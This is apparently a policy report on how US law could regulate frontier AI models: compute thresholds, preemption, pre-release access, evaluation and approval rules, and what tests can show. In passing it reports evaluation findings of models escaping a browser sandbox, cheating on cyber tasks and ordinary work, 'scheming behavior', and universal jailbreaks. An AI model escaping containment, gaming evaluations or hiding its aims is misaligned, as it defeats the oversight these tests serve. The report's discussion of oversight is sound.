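| 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion in use | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |

After this first run, developers adjust a model with fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The FRONTIER Act would count this computation too. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that these later stages took 10 to 20% of the total. At 20%, the total for the 200-billion-parameter model would rise to only 3 × 10^25. To reach 10^26, its developer would have to use more than three times as much computation in the later stages as in the first run.

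A model below the threshold may still be very capable, because the formula leaves out the quality of the training data and methods. It also leaves out the computation the model performs when people use it. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and often do better on hard problems with more time. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the main thresholds in the EU, the United States and Britain did not count this computation. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to build a frontier model without crossing a training threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

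OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it had almost certainly taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad. The computation behind leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a threshold that covered only the most advanced models when Congress set it could soon cover many ordinary ones. The regulator would then spend time on large but harmless models and still miss dangerous models below the threshold.

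How to count computation is open to dispute, because developers restart failed runs, abandon experiments and use one model to write training text for another. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would count all the computation a developer uses on a project, because any exclusion for failed runs or discarded versions could become a loophole. But it would leave out the computation used to create existing open resources, so a company that improved somebody else's open-weight model would count only the computation it added.

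### Internal, modified, foreign and distilled models

The FRONTIER Act covers a developer that keeps its most capable model for internal use, because the definition depends on training a model, not on selling it. Large developers would have to report regularly on the risks of internal use. But a developer counts as large only if it has both high revenue and high spending, so a company with billions from investors and nothing on sale could train the most powerful model in the world and still not qualify. Requiring either high revenue or high spending would solve this problem.

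The FRONTIER Act requires a new public report if a developer makes a "substantial modification" to a released model, which could mean adding a feature or publishing the model's parameters. The bill is less clear about other companies that modify the model. It counts the original training run together with any later work that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model above the threshold becomes a frontier developer, however little it spends, or that only the start-up's own work counts towards the threshold.

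Colorado's SB 205, a law on discrimination by AI systems, put duties on anyone who intentionally and substantially modified a system. A safety law could do the same, but limit the duties to changes likely to add dangerous capabilities or weaken safeguards. Otherwise the regulator could have to cover thousands of companies that had only trained a model on their own terminology.

Foreign developers may have no office, staff or assets in the United States for a regulator to reach. Thomas would therefore put the duties on the American companies that offer foreign models. If a foreign developer kept its model's parameters private, American cloud providers and resellers could not offer the model until the industry body had certified the version they used. Finance relies on intermediaries in a similar way, since foreign companies usually need American brokers to reach American investors.

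Thomas suggests a public registry for foreign open-weight models. The supervising agency would test models at public expense and list those that met American requirements, which would save each business from repeating the tests. If a model failed, whoever had submitted it could propose a fix and pay for another test. American businesses could deploy only listed models, and would have to attest, under threat of a penalty, that they had not fine-tuned a model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

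The registry would mainly control law-abiding businesses, which Thomas thinks account for most use and much of the risk. Someone planning an attack could download an unlisted model and run it privately. The largest models need expensive servers, which an attacker might have to rent from a host that the law covers, but smaller ones run on ordinary equipment. The agency would also have to test each model without its safeguards, because anyone who has the parameters can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. In the longer term, Google and Thomas want countries to recognise each other's tests. This would help with developers whose governments cooperate, but not with anonymous releases.

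The hardest case for a computation threshold is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose the trillion-parameter model in the example generates 10 trillion tokens of text, and a developer uses them to train a model with 30 billion parameters. Training the small model takes about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2% of the American threshold of 10^26. Generating the text takes about 2 × 10^25 more. Even if the developer had to count both, the total would exceed the EU's threshold but not the American one.

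A company-level rule would cover the small model if a large developer had made it, but not if a start-up had. The FRONTIER Act's only provision on models trained on another model's outputs is in its emergency powers, under which an order to stop using one model would normally extend to models later trained on its outputs. The bill would not bring the start-up's model under review until the government had issued such an order. A short capability test would bring it under review without one, provided the test's threshold was low enough.

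### Who can move the line

LawAI argues that any threshold will become obsolete, so the law should make updates quick and easy. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. At the growth rate above, the computation behind leading models increases sixteenfold in two years. The bill requires the official to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. If small models became dangerous, however, the official could not include them without a new act of Congress.

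The sponsors presumably wanted to assure small companies that an agency could not later extend the law to them. Thomas would give the supervising agency more freedom, including the power to replace the computation threshold with a capability test. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can raise or lower the threshold.

An American agency might try to cover more models by interpreting its statute broadly. This has been harder since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges may not defer to an agency's interpretation just because a statute is unclear.

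If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, officials might decide that a distilled model was "trained using" the larger model's computation as well as its own. Before *Loper Bright*, they would have needed only to show that this reading was reasonable. Now a court would look for the best reading, and the developer would have a good argument against theirs, because the bill expressly covers distilled models in its emergency powers, which suggests that Congress did not mean to cover them elsewhere.

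Congress can still give an agency discretion after *Loper Bright*. If a statute clearly authorises officials to define a term or set a number, judges check that they have stayed within their authority and reasoned properly. The FRONTIER Act grants this kind of authority over modifications by requiring the under secretary to write criteria for which changes are substantial. Congress could also expressly authorise the under secretary to lower the computation threshold, or to designate a smaller model on evidence of a listed danger. MetLife's victory suggests that the law should also specify what evidence is enough and whether the under secretary must consider cost.

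### One national rule or a federal minimum

Congress also has to decide whether to set a single national rule for frontier AI and bar states from regulating the same subject, which is called preemption, or to set a minimum and let states go further. If the national rule leaves out small models and states are barred from regulating them, neither federal nor state regulators can cover those models.

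In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft that would have barred for three years state laws on the development of AI models, but not on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks cross state lines. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

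The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report safety incidents. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws to developers. The advocacy group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill, according to Capitol Releases. The July bill goes further in one respect, because its preemption clause has no three-year limit.

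State attorneys general could also sue under the federal law. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) described the similar arrangement in the June draft as protection against relying on the federal government alone. State suits would help if federal officials did nothing, but a state could not sue over a violation while the US attorney general had a case pending on it. A half-hearted federal case could therefore delay state action.

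How much power states keep could depend on two ambiguities in the July bill. The bill bars states from adopting *or enforcing* laws that impose "new substantive obligations". "New" might cover only obligations in laws passed after the federal act, which would spare existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, or it might cover any obligation that the federal act does not contain. The bill also applies to developers of any AI model, but defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models. It is therefore unclear whether the ban would stop a state from requiring safety reports on a dangerous model below 10^26 operations. After *Loper Bright*, judges would settle both questions without deferring to the Commerce Department.

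The best argument for a single rule is consistency. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that two states with the same threshold might count operations differently, so that a model was covered in one but not the other. Congress could avoid much of this problem by prescribing one counting method while still letting states choose a lower threshold.

Financial regulation has long divided work between federal and state authorities by subject. In 1996, Congress ended state merit review of nationally traded securities but let states continue prosecuting fraud in the same offerings. Preempting state AI law is easier to justify if the federal agency can respond to unexpected dangers. As long as the agency can raise its thresholds but not lower them, a federal minimum is safer than preemption, because a state could act on a dangerous small model without waiting for Congress.

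## Duties before release: from notice to approval

Once Congress has decided which developers to cover, it has to decide what they must do before they release a model. The proposals range from a signed statement to a wait for official permission. Most of them contain one or more of these duties, listed from the weakest to the strongest:

- **Attestation:** the developer declares that it has tested the model and followed the required procedures.
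- **Notice:** the developer tells the regulator that it is about to release a particular model.
- **Compulsory access:** the developer has to let officials use the model before release, and they can test it if they want to.
- **Compulsory evaluation:** officials test the model before release, but they cannot forbid the release.
- **Approval:** the developer cannot release the model until a regulator has judged it acceptable.

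| Duty | Waiting period | Who tests | Who decides on release | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | None | The developer | The developer | There is no deadline |
| Notice | None, or a fixed number of days | The developer | The developer | The developer may release |
| Compulsory access | 21 or 45 days in two Senate bills | The government, if it chooses | The developer | The developer may release |
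| Compulsory evaluation | A limit set by law, in OpenAI's plan | The government | The developer | The developer may release, in OpenAI's plan |
| Approval | Until the regulator decides | The developer, the government or both | The regulator | The model stays off the market |

Suppose that the day before a developer plans to release a model, testers report that the model found and exploited a flaw in the software that runs a city's water pumps. The developer replies that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards and that the flaw exists only in the testers' copy of the software, a dispute that nobody can settle before the planned release.

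### Attestation and notice

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from Obernolte and Trahan, relies mainly on attestation. Under the July version, a frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risks, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026). The developer could publish the report on the day of release and could remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

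A very large developer would also have to satisfy a licensed private organisation, which would judge the company's safety framework rather than each model. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, the Commerce Department would intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

In the water-pump case, the developer could release the model on schedule. It might justifiably leave the finding out of its public report, because the details could help an attacker. Commerce officials could intervene only if they were willing to call the risk catastrophic and imminent based on one day's disputed evidence.

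With a notice rule, officials would at least know when a model was coming. A bill from U.S. Senator Mark Warner, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, includes a simple version alongside stronger duties. A company would have to register each frontier model with NIST before putting it on the market, though it could dispute the need to register. Registration alone would not give officials access to the model for testing. Notice is most useful when it starts a waiting period, as filing a registration statement does in securities law.

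*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compared state bills with international rules and found that the modest bills, which mirror what companies already do, had become law while the strictest had failed. Attestation adds little work for developers that already publish safety reports. It mainly affects those that would otherwise publish nothing, and it lets a regulator punish a developer for making a false statement.

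### Access without a veto

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers for access but does not compel them to give it. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The results determine which models count as "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government networks, runs the tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Because the threshold depends on cyber capabilities, a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen might fall outside the process.

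The government can have a covered model for up to 30 days. A May draft allowed up to 90, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR reads the 30 days as ending when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, who would then have their own early access before the public. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, describes the 30 days as those before the planned release. Utilities and software companies would have more time to prepare under BGR's reading.

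Warner's July bill would make access compulsory. At least 21 days before putting a frontier model on the market, a company would have to give the NSA's AI security centre the model's parameters and any software needed to run it. The NSA would also let operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, test the model's effect on their own computers. It would then send the developer nonbinding guidance. King & Spalding calls the result "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

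A later bill from Warner, with the Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, would require access 45 days before release. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. According to Warner's office, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The episode therefore gives little indication of how many senators would have voted for the bill.

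In the water-pump case, a developer that had met the July bill's deadline could still release the model the next day, and the NSA could only advise against it. A finding on the first day would be much more useful, because the city would have three weeks to repair its pumps. Access therefore helps even without a veto, but only if testers find the problem early and defenders can fix it. Three weeks would not be enough to protect a population against a new pathogen.

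Under the July bill, a company that missed the deadline for giving access would be fined for each day its model was on sale without the NSA's guidance. The company could therefore have to wait for advice it was free to reject. A slow NSA would have some power only over companies that had missed the deadline.

### Evaluation without a veto

On the day Trump signed his order, OpenAI proposed a compulsory test in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). CAISI would evaluate the capabilities and safeguards of the most capable models before public release. It would recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. Congress would set a time limit, and if CAISI missed it because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

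This would give the water-pump testers more influence than access alone. The developer could still go ahead, but customers would know that a government laboratory had raised a serious objection, and anyone harmed could cite that objection in court. The developer would presumably publish the objection without telling attackers how to exploit the flaw.

The time limit weakens the plan. If CAISI needed another week to repeat the test with the safeguards on, it would miss its deadline and the developer could release the model anyway. A developer could also benefit from supplying important files late. Congress could prevent that by starting the review period only when the developer had handed over everything the testers needed, and restarting it after a major change to the model. Securities law treats amended filings in a similar way.

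Commenting on the plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology argues that the test binds developers only as far as CAISI has the staff to keep up with their releases. She also points out that there is no agreed way to measure some of the dangers on OpenAI's list, including loss of control. OpenAI would delay the compulsory test until CAISI was ready, but it also wants a federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress overrode those laws before CAISI was ready, there could be a period with no working state rules or federal test.

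OpenAI would add one commercial penalty, a ban on federal agencies using frontier models that had not been through a recognised evaluation. A developer that released its model after CAISI missed the deadline might therefore be unable to sell it to federal agencies until the evaluation was complete. This would be a small loss for a company with few federal contracts.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, goes further. It would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme within 90 days of enactment. Developers could release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if they took part and handed over the code, training data, parameters and other material that officials requested. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

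Testers would look for signs that a model could escape human control, help a foreign adversary build weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. They would also look for "scheming behavior", in which a model hides its aims from the people in charge of it. The evaluations would cover serious damage to civil liberties and competition as well, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

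The bill makes some releases conditional on the developer taking part in tests, but it doesn't require the model to pass them, so it isn't an approval rule. In the water-pump case, a developer that had cooperated fully would have a good argument for releasing its model over the testers' objections. Officials might answer that the developer had not finished taking part, since the bill sets no deadline for testing any particular model. A court would probably have to decide, which is a poor way to settle an urgent safety dispute.

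In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal urged congressional leaders to hold a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). If Congress agreed, it could remove the ambiguity by choosing either a fixed testing period or a requirement to pass.

### Approval and the power to block

Many people use "approval" for two different rules. Under a true approval rule, a release is unlawful until the regulator approves it, whereas a power to block leaves the release lawful unless the regulator blocks it in time. American drug law started with a power to block in 1938 and moved to approval in 1962.

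The difference between a power to block and an approval rule matters most on the last day of a review. An official who could only block a release would have to decide before the review ended whether the disputed evidence about the water pumps justified an order, knowing that the developer might challenge it in court. Under an approval rule, the official could leave the application open and ask for another test. The developer would bear the cost of the delay, even if its explanation turned out to be right.

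On 10 June, Anthropic proposed a power to block releases when it published its *Advanced AI Framework* and an essay by Dario Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Khan describes the plan as a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The power to reverse a release would help with disputes like the one over the water pumps, because officials could allow a release and then recall the model if the next test confirmed the danger, although they could not recall an open-weight model.

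The aviation comparison suggests that officials should have more than the power to block models that have failed a test. In aircraft certification, an unresolved doubt counts against the manufacturer. If Congress gave officials only that blocking power, a developer could release a model despite unresolved doubts about it.

The draft that Senate Republican leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated in September would also let the government block models it judged unsafe, though developers could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan reports that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have and disagreed mainly over who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. That choice would affect every later step, because testers hired by the developer might never have reported the water-pump finding to the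 government.

The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz said the two sides had not agreed on a bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

A good approval process would try to settle the terms of such disputes before the last day. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator list its requirements while the developer is still training the model. The developer would plan an experiment for each requirement, and the regulator would check the results after training. If the model met every requirement, the regulator would issue a card setting out the conditions of release. The two sides would therefore agree months in advance whether to test the water-pump software with the safeguards on. The list could not cover a danger nobody had thought of, so the regulator would still need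 a way to add requirements late.

The executive order, Warner's bills and OpenAI's compulsory test are all tied to a model's release, so a developer may already be using the model internally before officials see it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups called for compulsory, independent evaluation of models before companies deployed them "both internally and externally", as well as binding, government-written standards. A rule for internal use would have to start much earlier, since a developer begins using parts of a model while still training it.

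Critics object to any official check before release. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that standards should grow out of experience with products in use, and that licensing would protect established companies from newcomers. Learning from experience works well when mistakes are small and reversible, but less well for the rare disasters these bills are meant to prevent, because the standards would come only after people had died. The argument about newcomers is stronger, because a small company with one product can less easily afford a long wait.

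### China's filing system

China already reviews AI services before their public launch. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, so companies that use generative AI only internally, or offer it only abroad, are exempt.

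A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, including subversion of the state, discrimination and theft of trade secrets. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses almost everything.

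The company can run these tests itself or hire someone else to run them. Provincial officials then examine the filing and try the service, and the national regulator makes the final decision. A company that wants to stay in business waits for acceptance, which has often taken months, even though the word "filing" suggests that it only has to give notice. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that officials turned registration into licensing and now have a veto over which AI products people can use.

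In China, the water-pump developer would have no automatic right to launch when a deadline passed. If officials raised a serious objection, the developer would have to satisfy them, however good its counterargument. But the standard's questions mostly concern what a chatbot may say, so the review might have missed the model's ability to attack a pump.

By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services. A government can therefore run compulsory reviews on a large scale if the tests are short and standard. Testing whether a model can carry out a new cyberattack takes much more skill and time, although an American regulator would have far fewer models to examine.

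Drawing on the Chinese case, the James Madison Institute warns that a government that controls a company's access to the market can demand other concessions in return for approval, including limits on speech. The risk is greatest when the approval criteria are vague or secret, because outsiders can't tell a safety demand from a political one.

### The summer of 2026

Trump's June order expressly created no licensing or preclearance requirement, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) noted. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described Fable 5 as the public version of Mythos 5 and the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5.

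The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the department sent the letter after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company that cannot reliably tell which of its users are foreign may have no safe choice but to switch off the product for everyone. Anthropic withdrew both models, and they returned on 1 July, 19 days after the restriction began.

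On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. According to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis firm RANE, OpenAI did not think this should become "the long-term default", but considered it the best way to get to a wider release. RANE warned that such restrictions could slow American developers and help Chinese ones sell competing models.

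In the same week, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary programme had in practice become compulsory preapproval. Axios's *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a series of decisions about individual companies, made without clear rules.

Officials' motives were also in doubt. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported a suspicion that they were punishing Anthropic, which had argued with the administration for almost a year over limits on the military use of Claude. The evidence about the safeguards may still have been sound, but without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether the department would have treated another company's model the same way.

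The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) announced a 4 August letter in which Warner and four other Democratic senators demanded an explanation of the administration's unpredictable oversight and opaque standards.

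### What a statute would have changed

Either of Warner's bills would have required that the government have access to the models for at least three weeks before release, and Anthropic might then have repaired the safeguards without withdrawing anything. But government testers could also have missed the weakness, so a law on pre-release review needs some way to deal with dangers that people discover later.

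Under a safety statute, officials could also have asked whether the weakness made the models dangerous in anyone's hands. Export controls deal with the danger of technology reaching foreigners, but an American criminal can use the same trick to get past a model's safeguards. Officials could then have chosen a remedy that fit the danger, such as switching off one capability while Anthropic repaired the safeguards.

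Congress could have required written reasons and a quick appeal. Export-control decisions are largely exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, the federal law that normally lets companies comment on new rules and challenge unreasonable decisions in court. Even without this exemption, an ordinary lawsuit would have taken longer than 19 days. Anthropic would probably have gained more if officials had been required to state exactly which repair would be enough and to check it within a few days.

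If Congress had passed OpenAI's plan, CAISI could not have withdrawn a model, but the Commerce Department would still have had its export powers. Developers would have gone through an orderly evaluation that carried no veto, then faced an improvised veto from another office. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the safety law the only way to block a release on safety grounds, with a narrow exception for genuine export cases.

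Just Security, an online law forum, points out that the president could not have created a compulsory preclearance system without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt to do so without it. The administration relied on existing export law in Anthropic's case and did not need a legal order in OpenAI's, because the company agreed. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products, which gave it a strong reason to agree.

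A statute could have made that pressure easier to resist. If the law had allowed a model to go on sale once a review ended without a stop order, OpenAI could have cited it and asked officials either to issue an order or to allow the release. The president would still have controlled the agency, and large developers would still have depended on the government for contracts, permits and other things. But a developer could more easily have shown unequal treatment in court if officials had been required to apply a published standard and explain each decision.

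### The cost of error

A review can mistakenly pass a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. Whether the review is worth having depends on how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does. The following figures are invented to show the calculation.

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $500 million. If tests catch 60% of dangerous models and the regulator blocks every one they catch, the review reduces the expected harm by 60%, or $300 million.

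The review delays every model, at a cost of $150 million each. False alarms, in which the regulator blocks a safe model, add an expected $50 million. This brings the total cost to $200 million and leaves a net gain of $100 million. If the tests catch only 30% of dangerous models, the review prevents $150 million of harm, for a net loss of $50 million. The review breaks even if the tests catch 40% of dangerous models.

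The answer also depends on the rule for what happens after a bad result. Suppose the tests catch 60%, but the regulator has no veto and developers act on only half of the warnings, whether true or false. The harm avoided falls to $150 million and the cost of false alarms to $25 million, but the delay still costs $150 million.

| | Expected harm avoided | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
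| Tests catch 60%, regulator blocks | $300 million | $200 million | $100 million gain |
| Tests catch 30%, regulator blocks | $150 million | $200 million | $50 million loss |
| Tests catch 60%, developers act on half | $150 million | $175 million | $25 million loss |

Developers might do better than this if they could tell true warnings from false ones. But they have a financial reason to regard true warnings as false, which is the usual argument for giving the final decision to someone else.

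The 1% chance of disaster is the least reliable number in the example, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. If the true chance is 0.5%, the review loses $50 million even with the better tests, and if it is 2%, the review gains $400 million. The calculation also counts a dollar of lost sales the same as a dollar of damage from an epidemic, with no separate value for lives. A regulator could reasonably give the worst outcomes extra weight, because a country can recover from a delayed product but not from a large number of deaths.

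It also leaves out that the developer and its customers bear most of the losses from delay, while the harm from a release falls largely on outsiders. A review can therefore benefit the country as a whole but leave the developer worse off, which is a reason to make the review compulsory.

The sum also omits effects that weaken the case for review. Blocking one model prevents less harm if a competitor releases a similar one a month later. Delay can hurt outsiders, for instance when a hospital has to wait for a model that would have found flaws in its software. Giving the NSA a copy of the parameters creates another place from which spies could steal them. Users may be less careful with a model that has passed. But the sum also omits a benefit of review, which is that developers that expect a serious test may repair their models before submitting them.

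Congress can change the cost of delay more easily than the chance of disaster. If government testers worked alongside the developer during its final checks, the review might delay release much less. If that cut the cost of delay from $150 million to $50 million, even the tests that catch 30% of dangerous models would produce a net gain of $50 million.

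## What a pre-release evaluation can show

The value of a pre-release review depends heavily on what share of dangerous models its tests catch. Nobody knows that share for today's tests, and a bad result can mean several things.

### Four claims a test can support

| Claim | How evaluators check it |
|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do something dangerous | They switch off its safeguards and set it hard tasks, such as breaking into a practice network |
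| Tendency: the model does dangerous things that nobody asked for | They give it work that offers chances to cheat or exceed its instructions |
| Safeguards: the developer's protections prevent misuse | Specialists try to get forbidden help past the model's refusals and filters |
| Procedure: the developer followed its own rules | An auditor compares the company's records with its safety framework |

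When OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model, Astra built an attack that escaped a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It said its safeguards had to cover both criminals using the model and the model itself taking unauthorised action. OpenAI later released Astra, so reaching the critical threshold did not rule out a release.

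The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security start-up Gray Swan, scores a model's safeguards and tendencies separately. An attacker seeking help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of getting past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon in one attempt. The same model cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks.

A regulator could lawfully refuse a release only if its evidence met the standard in its statute. If the law let it block models that pose a serious risk of misuse, evidence of capability alone would often not be enough, because the skills that help a criminal break into a network also help the network's owner defend it. The regulator would usually also have to show that the model's safeguards fail. For an open-weight release, evidence of capability might be enough, since anyone can remove the safeguards. If the danger was that the model would cause harm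 on its own, the regulator would need evidence that it was capable of doing so and tended to.

A breach of procedure shows that the developer was careless or dishonest, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. It would justify refusing to approve the model only if the law made compliance a condition of release.

If the testers in the water-pump dispute really had switched off the safeguards, their test showed only what the system could do without them. An official would need a second test, with the safeguards on, to justify blocking the release.

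### Audits and stress tests in finance

Financial auditors of American public companies check samples of the records and give an opinion on whether the accounts follow FASB's written rules. The closest AI equivalent is an audit of procedure, but each developer currently writes the framework that the auditor would apply, which is why Gadinis wants a standards board.

A bank stress test estimates what a disaster would do to a bank. The Federal Reserve runs one on the largest American banks. In 2025 it had five steps:

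1. The Federal Reserve published an imaginary recession, in which unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 33% and commercial property prices fell by 30%.
2. The 22 banks supplied detailed data on their loans and investments.
3. The Federal Reserve used its own models to estimate each bank's losses over nine quarters. For a loan, the expected loss is roughly the chance of default, times the share of the debt that the bank would not recover, times the amount owed.
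4. It combined these losses with the bank's income to find the lowest level that the bank's capital would reach.
5. It used the fall in capital to set the extra capital that the bank had to hold.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in risk-weighted assets and $12 billion of capital, a ratio of 12%. In the scenario it earns $4 billion and loses $7 billion, so its capital falls to $9 billion, or 9%. The three-point fall plus half a point for planned dividends gives a buffer of 3.5 points. Added to the basic minimum of 4.5%, this makes the requirement 8%. If the bank's capital ratio drops below that level, it has to limit its dividends and bonuses.

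In the 2025 test, the banks' combined losses came to more than $550 billion and their overall capital ratio fell from 13.4% to 11.6%, but every bank stayed above the minimum.

AI evaluators have no equivalent of the 4.5% minimum capital ratio for banks, because no law or agreed standard sets the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to sell. The White House may have set one in its unpublished testing framework.

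They also lack a loss model. In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3. They used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives success rates with 95% confidence intervals, but no accepted formula converts those rates into a number of real attacks or a financial loss. Both would also depend on how many criminals used the model, how fast defenders repaired their software and what rival models could do.

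The third gap is that AI evaluators have only a few years of results and no catastrophe to check them against, whereas banks' loss models draw on defaults in past recessions. The tests also change too fast to build up a long record. Hassabis would update them perhaps every quarter, which would keep them demanding but make it harder to compare models from different years.

Even an established test can omit the risk that causes a failure. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. The Federal Reserve had not yet stress-tested the bank, but the test would probably have missed the problem anyway because the 2022 scenario assumed very low interest rates.

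Publishing a test scenario is also safer in banking than in AI. The Federal Reserve announced its 2025 scenario in February and applied it to the banks' holdings at the end of the previous December, so the banks could not rearrange their loans to suit it. An AI developer that knew the evaluation questions in advance could train its model on them.

### Pre-release tests in 2026

By early May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to give it voluntary access to unreleased models.

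AISI publishes more about its results. It had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and found a universal jailbreak, a single technique for getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of forbidden request. GPT-5.5 was also one of the strongest models AISI had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks.

Outside testers usually have only weeks. METR, an independent evaluator, had one month in the spring with unreleased models at four companies, according to Gadinis. A developer may still be improving the model during that time. AISI tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before release and later received a newer one. AISI reported that the newer version did better and was the first model to complete both of its simulated networks. A regulator that relied on the first result would have underestimated the model.

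Evaluators can also underestimate a model by giving it too little computation. AISI found that when it raised the usual limits, agents solved harder tasks and the measured pace of progress changed. A failure under a tight limit may therefore show only that the model ran out of time, and a well-funded attacker could let it run for longer.

Success on a test can also mislead, because a model may find the answer by a route the testers did not intend. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that cheats has not demonstrated the skill being tested, although the cheating is evidence about its tendencies. Evaluators have to read the record of each run to tell whether the model cheated, and a single run can last many hours.

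Safeguards have improved unevenly. AISI reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart, but its testers have found weaknesses in every system they have examined. If a law required unbreakable safeguards, no model would pass. A workable standard would have to specify which dangers it covers and how much effort an attacker should need.

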